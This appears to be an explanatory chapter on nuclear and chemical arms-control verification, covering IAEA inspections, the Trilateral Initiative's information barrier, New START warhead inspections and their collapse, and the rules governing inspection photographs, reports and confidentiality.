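The IAEA's Action Team, a separate group that reported to the Director General and the UN Security Council, ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq. Kelley estimates that these inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, about 100 times as many as his assessment of South Africa's weapons took. IAEA staff accounted for the uranium, but for the weapon programme the team borrowed people from the nuclear laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services of a few countries. Almost all the Americans came from intelligence units of the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories.

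The team's centrifuge specialists came mainly from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, with several from the United States. Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons, but as partners in Urenco they already knew how to build centrifuges. The useful qualification was therefore prior knowledge of the secret being protected, which for bomb designs happens to coincide with citizenship of a nuclear-weapon state.

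This way of choosing inspectors gave Washington much influence. It initially offered an emergency search team that could call on several hundred people, most of them with high-level clearances. The IAEA did not use it, partly because a large team from the country that had led the war would not have been credible. But about 90% of the inspectors who raided two office buildings for documents in September 1991 were American. They found two progress reports that described Iraq's weapon programme and guided inspections for years. An American always held one of the Action Team's two deputy posts, and from 1992 the American deputy was on loan from a US nuclear laboratory.

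Secrecy also limited who could read the results. Iraq's long declaration of its nuclear programme contained sensitive design information, so the full text went only to the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states. Even with access this restricted, a US Army office later published unredacted parts of a draft on the internet. The Action Team's successor objected, and the United States was asked to take the document down.

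Uncleared staff were also a risk. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapon programme, defected to Jordan, where UNSCOM and the Action Team interviewed him. When he saw their interpreter, he told them to get the man out of the room, saying, "He works for me!" Kelley infers that the interpreter may have been working for both sides, and says the UN had few ways to vet new employees.

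Libya posed a smaller version of the problem. In December 2003 it revealed that it had drawings for a nuclear weapon, which it had obtained from Pakistan. An IAEA spokesman said the Agency had placed them under seal, according to CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix*. Kelley and the French head of the IAEA's Iraq team, both trained weapon engineers, had one day to study the drawings before they went to the United States and Britain. The drawings remained IAEA property, but the Agency did not want to hold them because it had no security procedures to protect them. Kelley writes that the two inspectors were in the US ambassador's office in Vienna when they received their instructions to hand the drawings over. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, was present.

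The inspectors worked out from the drawings which machine tools, explosives and factories Libya would need to make the parts, then looked for them at about 20 sites. The whole job took around 30 person-days. An inspector who could not read the drawings could hardly have known what to look for, which is probably the best argument for sending people who already know the secret.

But in public they said only that the drawings showed an arrangement of metal and explosives consistent with an implosion weapon, in which explosives compress the nuclear material, and that the IAEA could not judge whether it would work. Their duty of secrecy forbade them to confirm or deny that the drawings were accurate, so outsiders received a weaker statement than two weapon engineers could presumably have made. Kelley's part in all three investigations also shows how few suitable people the IAEA had. He is the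 main published source for much of this history, which makes it difficult to check his account against anyone else's.

### The Trilateral Initiative

South Africa had given up its weapons, and Libya had never built one. The method that worked there is much less suitable for states that still have nuclear arsenals. An American engineer inspecting a Russian warhead would not learn how to build a bomb, but he might learn how Russian warheads differ from American ones and where they are vulnerable. Russia would have as much reason to keep him out as to keep out an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons.

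The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. After the Cold War, both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their forces needed. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that material taken out of weapon programmes stayed out. Normal inspections were unsuitable because some of the material was still in weapon parts, whose shape, mass or composition was secret.

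Shea headed the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout its existence. He describes four levels of verification that the participants considered:

1. Accept only material that no longer contained any secrets.
2. Accept secret forms of the material, without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts.
3. Confirm that each object was a warhead or a particular part of one, including the model.
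4. Start earlier, when warheads came off missiles or other delivery systems.

They chose level 2. Inspectors could then establish that a container held the kind of plutonium used in weapons, but not that anyone had dismantled a weapon to obtain it. Level 3 would have let inspectors establish more, but it would also have revealed more sensitive information and required an authentic warhead to compare the others against.

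The material was to stay under monitoring indefinitely, with a few exceptions, such as plutonium that had become unusable. This was a stronger commitment than the United States had made in 1993, when it placed ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards but kept the right to withdraw them.

The participants also needed to decide how many containers to check. They assumed that a state taking back about 1% of the monitored stock could be strategically important. If 1% of the containers in a very large store held dummies, inspectors would have to measure about 300, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. The instrument therefore had to be practical for routine use as well as secure.

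### How the information barrier works

The participants first looked for an instrument that could identify the plutonium but was incapable of picking up secrets. They found none. They decided instead to keep the sensitive measurements behind an information barrier. Mayhew describes the resulting prototype, a large box known as AVNG. A check would go as follows:

1. The host places a closed container inside the box. Inspectors never see the object.
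2. A detector records the object's gamma rays. Different isotopes, or forms, of plutonium emit gamma rays with different energies, which reveal whether plutonium is present and in what proportions the isotopes occur.
3. Another detector counts neutrons and records how many arrive together. The system combines this with the gamma-ray result to calculate the mass of plutonium.
4. The system compares its results with thresholds that the parties have agreed in advance.
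5. A green light means yes and a red light means no. The measurements themselves stay inside the box, and a "secure" mode disables the system if anyone opens it.

The box checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether that plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than the minimum agreed for that facility. The parties defined weapons-grade as at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

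Both detectors are needed to calculate the total mass of plutonium. Suppose a container holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, of which 6% is plutonium-240 and the rest plutonium-239. The neutrons come mostly from the plutonium-240, so the neutron count indicates about 120 grams of that isotope. The gamma rays indicate that it makes up 6% of the plutonium, and dividing 120 grams by 0.06 gives the total of 2,000 grams. The ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is nearly 16 to 1, well above the threshold. If the facility's minimum is 1.5 kilograms, the inspector sees three green lights, exactly as she would if the container held 3 kilograms.

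The parties have to fix the thresholds beforehand, because enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. An inspector who could choose a new mass threshold after each answer could narrow a mass between zero and 8 kilograms to a range of about 8 grams with ten answers. Kelley points out that masses are especially revealing when someone can match them to a particular weapon. A single minimum for a whole facility reveals much less.

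The box was to be only the first stage of monitoring. Containers would then go to a conversion plant, where workers would remove the plutonium's secret properties and prepare it for use as reactor fuel. The IAEA would watch the perimeter and use its normal methods to measure everything that came out, since the material would no longer be secret. Inspectors would enter once a year under managed access to check that nobody was storing weapon parts inside or had made a hidden opening. Shea adds that the plants would have had to follow architectural plans agreed by the parties, because the IAEA could not easily verify a building it had never seen under construction.

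### Whether both sides can trust the box

A host may worry that someone has hidden a recorder or transmitter in the instrument, while inspectors may worry that its light turns green whatever is in the container. As with the OPCW's blinded instrument, inspectors cannot look at the readings to check that the instrument works properly.

Deciding who should supply the equipment is difficult. According to Mayhew, if the IAEA supplied it, the United States or Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods. They might then reject it without saying why, or never return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. Under START I, by contrast, an escort who objected to a piece of equipment had to give a reason.

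The participants agreed that all three parties should take part in designing, building, testing and authenticating the equipment. Tests on samples with known contents can help, because both sides can check the result. A sample above the mass threshold should produce a green light, and one below it a red light. But a hidden switch could make the equipment work properly during tests and give a false result on the real object. Joint work makes such a switch harder to install, but not impossible.

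American and Russian laboratories kept developing the prototype after the initiative ended, demonstrating it in 2009 and testing it until 2010. The demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials. The IAEA would still have to authenticate the system itself before using it, so the work reassured the host more than the inspectorate.

The three parties' working group was more confident, and its final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Laura Rockwood argues in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* that the initiative showed inspectors could verify even classified material without access to sensitive information. These claims seem too strong, because the parties were still debating how to authenticate the equipment when the work stopped. They had completed the method only for plutonium, although weapons also use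 highly enriched uranium. They had also not agreed on costs, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year, or on how hard plutonium must be to recover before monitoring could end.

Accounts also differ on why nobody put the system into use. Kelley says the risk of leaking design information to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons was judged too great. Shea instead says that the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and that a separate plutonium agreement between the two countries had taken attention away from the initiative. Shea had a stake in his project's reputation, but the laboratories' later work supports his explanation, because they would have had little reason to spend another eight years on a device already ruled out over the risk of leaks. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood maintain that the model agreement drafted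 during the initiative could still be a basis for new ones.

### Exercises with imitation weapons

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons might follow the dismantlement of a warhead. In their 2009 exercise they reversed roles, with Norway playing a state with nuclear weapons and British specialists playing inspectors from a state without them. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The two countries also designed an information barrier together, which they could do because neither had to expose a real weapon to the other.

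Role reversal lets British officials experience the restrictions they would impose on others, and it gives Norwegians practice in protecting a secret. It is a much weaker test of whether a secret would leak, because the Norwegian hosts had no real weapon design to lose. Managed access in a weapons plant also requires escorts to watch every uncleared inspector, and someone to check each room for revealing objects before the team enters. A cleared inspector such as Kelley could simply look at the designs.

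Seals and cameras can help inspectors track an object between rooms and check that nobody has swapped it, but they cannot establish what the object was before the inspectors first saw it. A state could present a dummy containing enough weapons-grade plutonium to pass every test, dismantle it in front of the inspectors and keep the real warhead elsewhere. The participants in the Trilateral Initiative had left the same gap by choosing not to confirm that objects were warheads.

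Later exercises involved more countries. The United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway for one at a British air force base in 2017. France and Germany organised others at Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022, in which an international group of inspectors monitored a simulated dismantlement. These exercises also used imitation weapons, so they could improve procedures but not show how a government would behave with its own warheads at stake.

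### Fewer inspectors or weaker conclusions

If only people who already know how to build nuclear weapons may inspect them, every other country has to rely on what a few governments' citizens report. After the dispute over Americans in UNSCOM, many governments would find that hard to accept. Pairing inspectors from different nuclear-weapon states helps a little. Inspectors in South Africa included an American and, for one visit, a Russian, and those in Libya included an American and a Frenchman. A finding that an American and a Russian agree on is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda, though both countries could share an interest in keeping other states ignorant.

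An information barrier lets a Norwegian or Brazilian inspector read the result as well as an American can. But inspectors learn only the answers to questions that the parties chose in advance, and they cannot follow up on anything odd. A barrier would have been little use in Libya, where nobody yet knew what to ask and the inspectors found out what to look for by reading the drawings.

An inspection might combine the methods. Cleared experts from two nuclear-weapon states could examine one warhead closely enough to confirm it was real. A machine could then compare the other warheads with it while inspectors from any country watched the machine's indicator lights. The owner would still have to show the first warhead to a rival's weapon designers.

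## New START inspections, 2010 to 2026

For nine years, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's deployed nuclear warheads from within five metres. They needed no information barrier because they did not have to establish how a warhead worked, or even that it was nuclear. The host could keep each warhead covered during the count.

The United States and Russia did this under New START, which their presidents signed on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired. The new treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Its inspection rules are in Part Five of its Protocol and in the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*. The American government explained Part Five to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

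### Who could come

Each country could list up to 300 inspectors, all its own citizens. The host could object to an inspector only on START I's narrow grounds of indictment, conviction, expulsion or an earlier breach of the inspection rules, but it could still refuse aircrew freely. If the host discovered one of these grounds after accepting someone, the other side had to take that person off the list, and recall them at once if they were already in the host country.

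The two sides exchanged lists of inspectors within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force and then had 30 days to issue visas. Inspections could begin on day 60, which left five days to spare. Each side could amend its list once every 45 days, adding up to 30 names each time. At that rate, replacing all 300 inspectors would take more than 13 months, compared with about nine months for START I's 400.

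Inspectors could travel on a special inspection aircraft or a scheduled commercial flight. They could also share an aircraft with a mission under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory.

### One visit to a missile base

Suppose an American team wanted to inspect a Russian base with missiles in underground silos. The visit would go as follows:

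1. Washington gave at least 32 hours' notice of the team's arrival, without naming the base. Russia had to approve the flight plan at least three hours before the aircraft left its last stop outside Russian airspace.
2. Up to ten inspectors landed at one of two points of entry. At least two had to speak Russian. Escorts examined their equipment.
3. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. The base then had an hour to stop moving missiles out, and could not start putting warheads on missiles or taking them off.
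4. Russia had 24 hours to get the team there.
5. In a briefing of up to an hour, the escort stated in writing how many warheads were on each of the base's deployed missiles.
6. The team leader then chose one of those missiles. The leader could also choose one launcher that Russia had declared empty.
7. Inspectors counted the warheads on the chosen missile. This had no fixed time limit.
8. They had up to 24 hours to check the other missiles and launchers at the base's maintenance facility, unless some of the team had already done so during the count. The two sides could agree to add up to eight hours.
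9. After completing a report with the escort, the team went back to the point of entry. It had to leave Russia within 24 hours unless it was going on to another inspection.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters because Russia had to commit itself to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would choose, so a single count tested the whole declaration. Step 3 prevented Russia from correcting a false number while the team was on its way. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were present, the team leader could name another base or go home without using up one of the year's visits.

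Inspectors brought simple tools such as measuring tapes, magnetic compasses, flashlights and pocket calculators. The treaty presumed that listed models were harmless, but the host could still impound a tool it suspected someone had modified. The host could also impound personal electronics, which inspectors could not use at the site.

The host supplied the satellite receivers that confirmed the location of a silo, so the Americans needed to know that nobody had tampered with them. At the point of entry, the two sides tested each receiver at two places with known coordinates, one chosen by an escort and one by an inspector. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a container, which the escort kept until they reached the silo. A reading within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude counted as a match. Twelve seconds of latitude is about 370 metres, which is accurate enough to distinguish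 widely spaced silos but adds little to what a rival already knows from its satellites.

The escort decided where inspectors could go in the country. Inspectors could speak to the base's staff only through the escort, and they called their embassy on equipment the host controlled. The escort also chose where they stood, but at a silo they had to be able to see its upper edge, normally from within 50 metres. They could watch that edge without interruption from when the door opened until the warheads were ready for viewing or had left the silo. The host could therefore limit what else inspectors saw, but it could not legally take the warheads out of their sight and bring back fewer.

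### Counting warheads under covers

A long-range missile carries its warheads in reentry vehicles, usually cones, which protect them as they fall through the atmosphere. A rival can learn from a reentry vehicle's exact shape and surface how accurate it is and how hard it would be to intercept. A rival can also learn from how the vehicles sit on the missile's front section. New START let the host cover each reentry vehicle, along with the platform beneath it and any other equipment.

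Before the count, the host usually had to remove a protective shroud and put on the covers, which it could do out of the inspectors' sight. Inspectors first checked that the room contained no other warheads, then watched or sealed its exits during the work. When the front section was ready, each inspector could look at it for up to 15 minutes from within five metres. If Russia had declared three warheads, inspectors should have seen three covered cones. They could then check the room and the space under the shroud for a fourth warhead.

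The host could also cheat by using a cover big enough to hide two warheads. Inspectors could therefore measure a hard cover before the host put it on. They could look at a soft cover to see its general shape but could not measure it. Neither kind of cover was allowed to prevent an accurate count.

Inspectors did not need to confirm that each cover hid a real weapon, because the treaty counted every reentry vehicle as one warhead, even if it carried a conventional explosive. A country that added a dummy would only have used up part of its own limit. Dummies help a country cheat only if it has promised to dismantle warheads, so covers would not have solved the Trilateral Initiative's problem.

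### Showing that an object was not nuclear

Some missiles also carry decoys or ballast, which did not count towards the limit. Inspectors could ask the host to show that these objects were not nuclear, and the host could choose to do this with a neutron detector. A reading close to the natural background suggests that an object contains no plutonium.

The escort operated the detector, while inspectors watched and chose the point on the object to measure. First, the escort took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile. If their average was *B*, the object passed when the average of two readings beside it was no higher than

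*B* + 4√*B*

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. With a background of 400, it was 480.

The margin allows for random variation in neutron counts. When the object emits nothing, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about √*B*, so a harmless object would exceed the limit only about once in 30,000 tests. But a higher background makes a weak source easier to miss. An object can add 40 counts and still pass when the background is 100, and 80 when it is 400. The escort normally had to find another place if the background average was above 450.

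The inspectors could see the actual neutron counts, unlike with the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier. This gave away little because the host pointed the detector only at objects it had declared harmless. If real warheads were still beside the object, the host could use shields to keep their neutrons away from the detector. The method could miss highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons. If an object's count exceeded the limit, the inspectors recorded this in their report, and the two governments had to settle what it meant.

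### Why fewer visits seemed enough

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors on each list | Up to 400 | Up to 300 |
| Resident monitors at missile factories | Allowed | None |
| Warheads on a missile | A fixed number for each type | The number actually on it |
| Comparable visits a year | 28 | 18 |

New START allowed ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. During ratification, American officials argued that the cut from 28 inspections a year under START I to 18 was smaller than it looked. START I had required separate inspections to count warheads and to check a base's other declared missiles. A Type One visit to a missile base did both, so officials treated ten of them as equivalent to 20 START I inspections, which made 28 with the eight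 Type Two visits. They also pointed out that there were fewer sites to visit, 35 in Russia compared with about 70 across the former Soviet Union when START I began.

Every missile and heavy bomber now also had a unique identifier, which inspectors could read and compare with the other side's declarations. This made it hard for Russia to pass off one missile as two by showing it at two bases.

These are good arguments, but the smaller quota still left a small sample. If a country had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and the other side checked ten missiles a year at random, inspectors would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation within a year and 88% within two. If only 1% of the missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would have been about 10% a year. The treaty was therefore much better at deterring widespread cheating than at finding a few overloaded missiles,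 which would also have mattered less militarily.

The loss of the resident monitors is harder to make up for. New START required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left a factory, instead of keeping American inspectors at the gate at Votkinsk. The United States knew from the notice when to look by satellite, but it had nobody at the gate to spot a missile that Russia had not announced.

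The State Department counted 328 inspections by the two countries together. Their combined quotas allowed 324 in the treaty's first nine years, so they seem to have used almost every inspection available before the pandemic.

### How the inspections stopped

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted efforts to restart them. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), this left both countries relying largely on their own intelligence.

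On 8 August 2022, Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that Russia was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It said Washington wanted to resume visits on terms that favoured the United States. Western sanctions had ended normal flights between the two countries, and American allies had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. The ministry also complained that Russian inspectors and aircrew faced visa problems in transit, and said American inspectors had no such difficulties getting to Russia.

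The State Department replied that its sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming. In January 2023 it told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to meet in the joint commission that handled disputes.

Russia exempted every site in the country from inspection because of travel problems, citing a clause that let a country exempt sites in exceptional circumstances. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives two American examples of such circumstances: an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged by a natural disaster. It adds that both sides had agreed to use the clause infrequently. Russia's exemption went well beyond this.

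Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023, by then citing broader reasons. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases and asked how it could expect to inspect them. Moscow said it would continue to respect the limits on warheads and missiles. Washington called the suspension legally invalid. In June 2023 it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, rejected their pending applications and cancelled the clearance numbers of Russian inspection aircraft as countermeasures.

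### Whether travel rules became an indirect veto

Neither government complained about a particular inspector, but inspectors on the accepted list still needed visas and a way to travel to the other country.

New START addressed part of this problem by setting a deadline for visas, requiring standing clearance numbers for inspection aircraft and obliging the host to approve flight plans in time. But these duties bound only the United States and Russia, so a European country that closed its airspace to Russian aircraft was not breaking the treaty. The alternatives were also gone, because commercial flights between the United States and Russia had ended and both countries had left the Open Skies Treaty by the end of 2021. Russia's difficulty was therefore probably real, even if Washington was right that its sanctions did not formally bar anyone.

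Two willing governments could probably have solved this difficulty. The treaty let a host change the route for inspection aircraft with 30 days' notice. Only the Bering Strait separates Russia from Alaska, so a Russian aircraft could in principle have reached the United States without flying over a third country. The reasons Russia later gave for the suspension also suggest that visas and flights were not the main obstacle, so it would be too strong to say that an American travel veto ended the inspections.

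The American measures of June 2023 were a much clearer veto. They kept out every Russian inspector, and Washington did not need to show that any of them had been indicted, convicted or expelled. The measures had little practical effect because Russia had already stopped inspections, but they show that the narrow grounds for objection could do little to stop a government that wanted to keep everyone out. The prospect of losing its own inspections in return discouraged a government from refusing all inspectors, but only as long as both governments wanted inspections.

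### After the treaty expired

The two countries extended New START by five years in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. There was little sign of those talks when the six months ended. In August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

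Russia and the United States blame each other for the treaty's end. Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, and received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ*. Russia's envoy in Geneva said the treaty ended because the United States wanted to maintain its nuclear capability, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Donald Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits. Moscow also wants future talks to take account of British and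 French weapons.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No agreement has replaced New START's inspections. Russia's offer, as VietNamNet describes it, was to keep the warhead limits, and accepting it would not by itself have restored inspections.

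## Photographs, notes and reports: what may leave the site

A New START team left a Russian base with a report signed by both sides, any photographs the escort had taken for the team, and whatever its members had written down or remembered. The escort controlled the camera and could add clarifications to the report, but had no right to read the inspectors' papers. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention work under similar rules, and the convention also regulates what happens to the information once it reaches the OPCW.

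### Why the host takes the photographs

A photograph can record things that nobody at the site noticed, such as a serial number on a crate in the background. This is probably why hosts have insisted on taking the pictures themselves. The INF Treaty gave the escort control of the camera on most visits, and START I made this the general rule.

Under START I's inspection protocol (on the FAS website), the inspecting country supplied the camera but only the host could use it. Inspectors who had a question about an object or building first asked the escort to explain it, and could ask for a photograph if the explanation didn't settle the matter. The escort then took two photographs, one after the other, and each side kept one. The camera had to produce instant prints, so neither side left with undeveloped film that might show more than the other expected.

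Inspectors could ask for a photograph only to settle a question of this kind. For example, if a team found 20 missiles where the host had declared 20, it left with the count but no photographs. An inspector who noticed an unfamiliar radar on the way had no grounds under the protocol to ask the escort to photograph it.

New START kept the rule but made the host supply the equipment: a digital camera of at least 10 megapixels, a memory card, a tripod and a colour printer. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure:

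1. Inspectors and the escort look at the camera's screen and agree on the view and angle.
2. The escort stands a measuring stick against the object and takes the photograph.
3. The escort prints it, and inspectors check that the print is sharp and detailed enough.
4. The escort prints two more copies for the report. Each has a description in English and Russian, and the team leader and an escort sign it.

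The object had to fill at least 80% of the picture's height or width, which made the photograph more useful as evidence and left less room for anything in the background.

Using the host's camera removed the risk that inspectors had hidden a recorder in their own, but it created a risk that the host had altered the camera or printer. Inspectors were partly protected because they could compare the print with the object in front of them, and because the camera and printer had to be commercially available models.

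Under the procedure, inspectors received prints but had no right to the digital file. At a typical 300 dots per inch, a print of the minimum size (10 by 15 centimetres) holds about 2 million dots, a fifth of what the camera recorded. An analyst at home therefore had less detail than the host.

### The signed report

Inspectors and escorts also recorded measurements together. Under START I, one person from each side signed every measurement immediately. A result within 3% of the declared figure was acceptable, so a missile declared as 20 metres long could measure up to 60 centimetres longer or shorter. New START kept this margin and required inspectors to measure each dimension at least twice and use the average.

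After a START I inspection, the team leader normally had about two hours to give the escort a written report. It covered the type of inspection, the number and types of treaty items the team had seen, and all the measurements, and it included the photographs and site diagram. The host could add written comments, the team leader and an escort signed, and each side kept a copy. Either side could also use the report to record a belief that the other had broken the rules during the visit, if they could not resolve the matter at the site, and the other could reply.

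New START's report was similar. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the team leader produced two originals, each in English and Russian. The inspecting side could record anything it still found ambiguous, and the host could add clarifications. Both governments then had the same record of each measurement, even if they disagreed about what it meant.

The resident monitors at missile factories wrote a monthly report, due within three days of the end of the month. It gave the number of vehicles that had left through the main gate carrying declared treaty missiles, and the measurements of the missiles' containers. Each month, the host signed this record of how many declared missiles the factory had shipped.

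Giving each side a copy also protects against losses like that of the IAEA's reports on South Africa's nuclear weapons.

The treaties differ more on publication. Under START I, as under the INF Treaty, inspectors needed their own government's consent to disclose what they had learned. Under New START, they needed both governments' consent to disclose it publicly. An American inspector who found extra warheads on a Russian missile could have told Washington at once but would have needed Moscow's agreement to tell a newspaper. The rule covered inspectors, so it did not by its terms stop the American government from making the accusation itself.

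| | START I | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes photographs | The escort, with the inspecting country's camera | The escort, with the host's camera | The host's or the plant's representatives |
| When inspectors may ask for one | When an object or building raises a question | When an object or building raises a question | Whenever their task requires it |
| Who keeps copies | Each side | Each side | Each side |
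| Inspectors' own papers | Legally protected | Legally protected | Legally protected |
| Who signs | Team leader and escort sign the report | Team leader and escort sign the report | Team leader signs the preliminary findings, and the host countersigns |
| Who receives the report | The two governments | The two governments | The inspected state and the OPCW's Director-General |
| What inspectors may disclose | Nothing without their own government's consent | Nothing in public without both governments' consent | Nothing about a state to anyone outside the OPCW's staff |

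### How chemical inspectors write up a visit

Chemical inspectors have a broader right to photographs. Under the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they can request one even if no question has arisen. The team decides whether each picture shows what it asked for, and the host must take another if the picture doesn't. Inspectors may also examine any documents and records they consider relevant.

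Suppose a routine inspection ends at noon on 1 March. The report would go through these stages:

1. During the visit, inspectors ask the host to clear up anything ambiguous. If the explanation is not enough, they may have the object or building photographed. If the question is still open, they must tell OPCW headquarters immediately.
2. By noon on 2 March, the team meets the host and hands over its preliminary findings in a standard format. With them comes a list of all samples, copies of data and other material it is taking away. The team leader signs the document, and the host's representative countersigns it.
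3. By 11 March, the inspectors finish a factual report limited to matters that bear on compliance. It also describes how well the host cooperated. Inspectors who saw things differently may attach their own observations.
4. The inspected state receives the report immediately and may add written comments.
5. By 31 March, the report and comments go to the Director-General.
6. If anything remains uncertain, the Director-General asks the state to explain. If that fails, or if the facts suggest a violation, he or she must inform the Executive Council without delay.

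Challenge inspections follow their own rules wherever these differ.

By countersigning the document at stage 2, the host confirms only that it has taken note of it, not that it accepts the findings. But the countersignature makes it hard for the host to claim later that a sample came from somewhere else. The list also lets an honest company know exactly what has left its plant.

Samples get further protection. The host may keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own test and challenge the result. If analysis on site is not enough, at least two laboratories chosen by the OPCW must examine the sample. OPCW staff must account for all of it, and the laboratories must return whatever is left to them. This makes it harder for anyone to keep some of a company's product and study it later for commercial reasons.

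A guilty host also benefits from the procedure, because it may see the full report nearly three weeks before the Director-General does. It could use that time to prepare an explanation or clean a reactor. Inspectors must report unresolved questions to headquarters immediately, which reduces this advantage. They may use codes for their messages, so the host need not learn how much they suspect.

Limiting what goes into the report can also keep inspectors from noticing patterns across sites. An unusual pump may seem irrelevant at one pesticide plant but look suspicious once inspectors find the same model at two others. If the first team followed the rules and did not record the pump because it seemed incidental, nobody can make the comparison.

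### The OPCW's rules on confidential information

The Confidentiality Annex, as published by the OPCW, covers information after inspectors have collected it. Information counts as confidential if the state it concerns says so, and the state doesn't have to show that disclosure would do harm. The Director-General may also treat information as confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the Convention. A classification system sets how sensitive each item is and how long it stays protected.

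The annex limits who in the OPCW can read a document. Each job description specifies what confidential information the post requires, and staff see only what they need to know. The OPCW also has to store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows. An employee who copied a file would then find it harder to work out whose secrets it contained.

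Inspectors must take away no more confidential information than they need. Photographs and plans that are useful only for inspecting one plant may stay locked up there, much as sensitive design information can under IAEA safeguards. This protects the company from leaks at the OPCW's headquarters, but it keeps possible evidence in a building the host controls, so the inspectors would want their own seal on the cabinet. They can ask for the seal in the plant's agreement, which has to cover on-site storage.

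Other member states receive much less than the inspected state does. They routinely get each other's declarations and general reports on the results of verification. If necessary, the OPCW must make the contents of an inspection report less sensitive before sending them to anyone else. A government that receives confidential information must protect it at the level the OPCW sets and, if asked, explain how it does so.

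OPCW staff have two overlapping duties of secrecy. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that ends five years after they leave. A separate clause, with no time limit, forbids staff to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. The OPCW also considers an inspector's record on confidentiality in performance reviews, which gives current staff a reason to be careful but doesn't affect former staff.

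If a member state alleges a breach, the Director-General must promptly open an investigation. The Director-General must also open one without a complaint if there is enough evidence. Staff who broke the rules face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the Director-General may waive their legal immunity so that a court can try them. A state could demand an investigation to harass a capable inspector, though objecting to that person's designation would usually be easier.

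These measures punish the person responsible but may do little for the victim. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable recipe could not expect the organisation to pay. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. The Convention left the commission's procedures for the member states to settle later.

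### Notebooks, laptops and memory

The Convention gives inspectors' papers, including their handwritten notes, the same protection as a diplomat's papers, and START I did too. If an American inspector had to travel urgently to the embassy in Moscow, the Russian escort could search his suitcase but not his papers.

Electronic devices had much weaker protection. Under New START, the host examined a personal device, such as a laptop or phone, each time an inspector brought it into the country. Inspectors could not use the device at the site, and the escort kept control of it. The difference makes sense because a phone can record sound and location unnoticed and photograph a hundred pages in a few minutes, while a notebook contains only what someone has taken the time to write.

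The protection of notebooks makes some other rules hard to enforce. Chemical inspectors may not record incidental information, but the host cannot open a notebook to check. The Verification Annex also entitles the host to copies of the information and data the OPCW has gathered about its plant. The annex doesn't specify whether this includes handwritten notes, so a host could claim them and the inspectors could reply that their papers are protected.

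The observer at a challenge inspection is a bigger problem, because observers work for the accusing government but the Convention protects their papers in the same way as an inspector's. A host that lets the observer into a sensitive building cannot find out what the observer has written about it, which is another reason to limit the observer's access.

Inspectors leave with whatever they remember, so restrictions on records best protect details that are hard to memorise. An inspector would struggle to memorise a table of reactor temperatures or judge from memory whether a missile stage was 2.87 or 3.07 metres long. She would easily remember that half the machines were idle or that the crates carried the name of a foreign supplier. Inspectors can also compare memories afterwards and reconstruct more than any one of them could alone.

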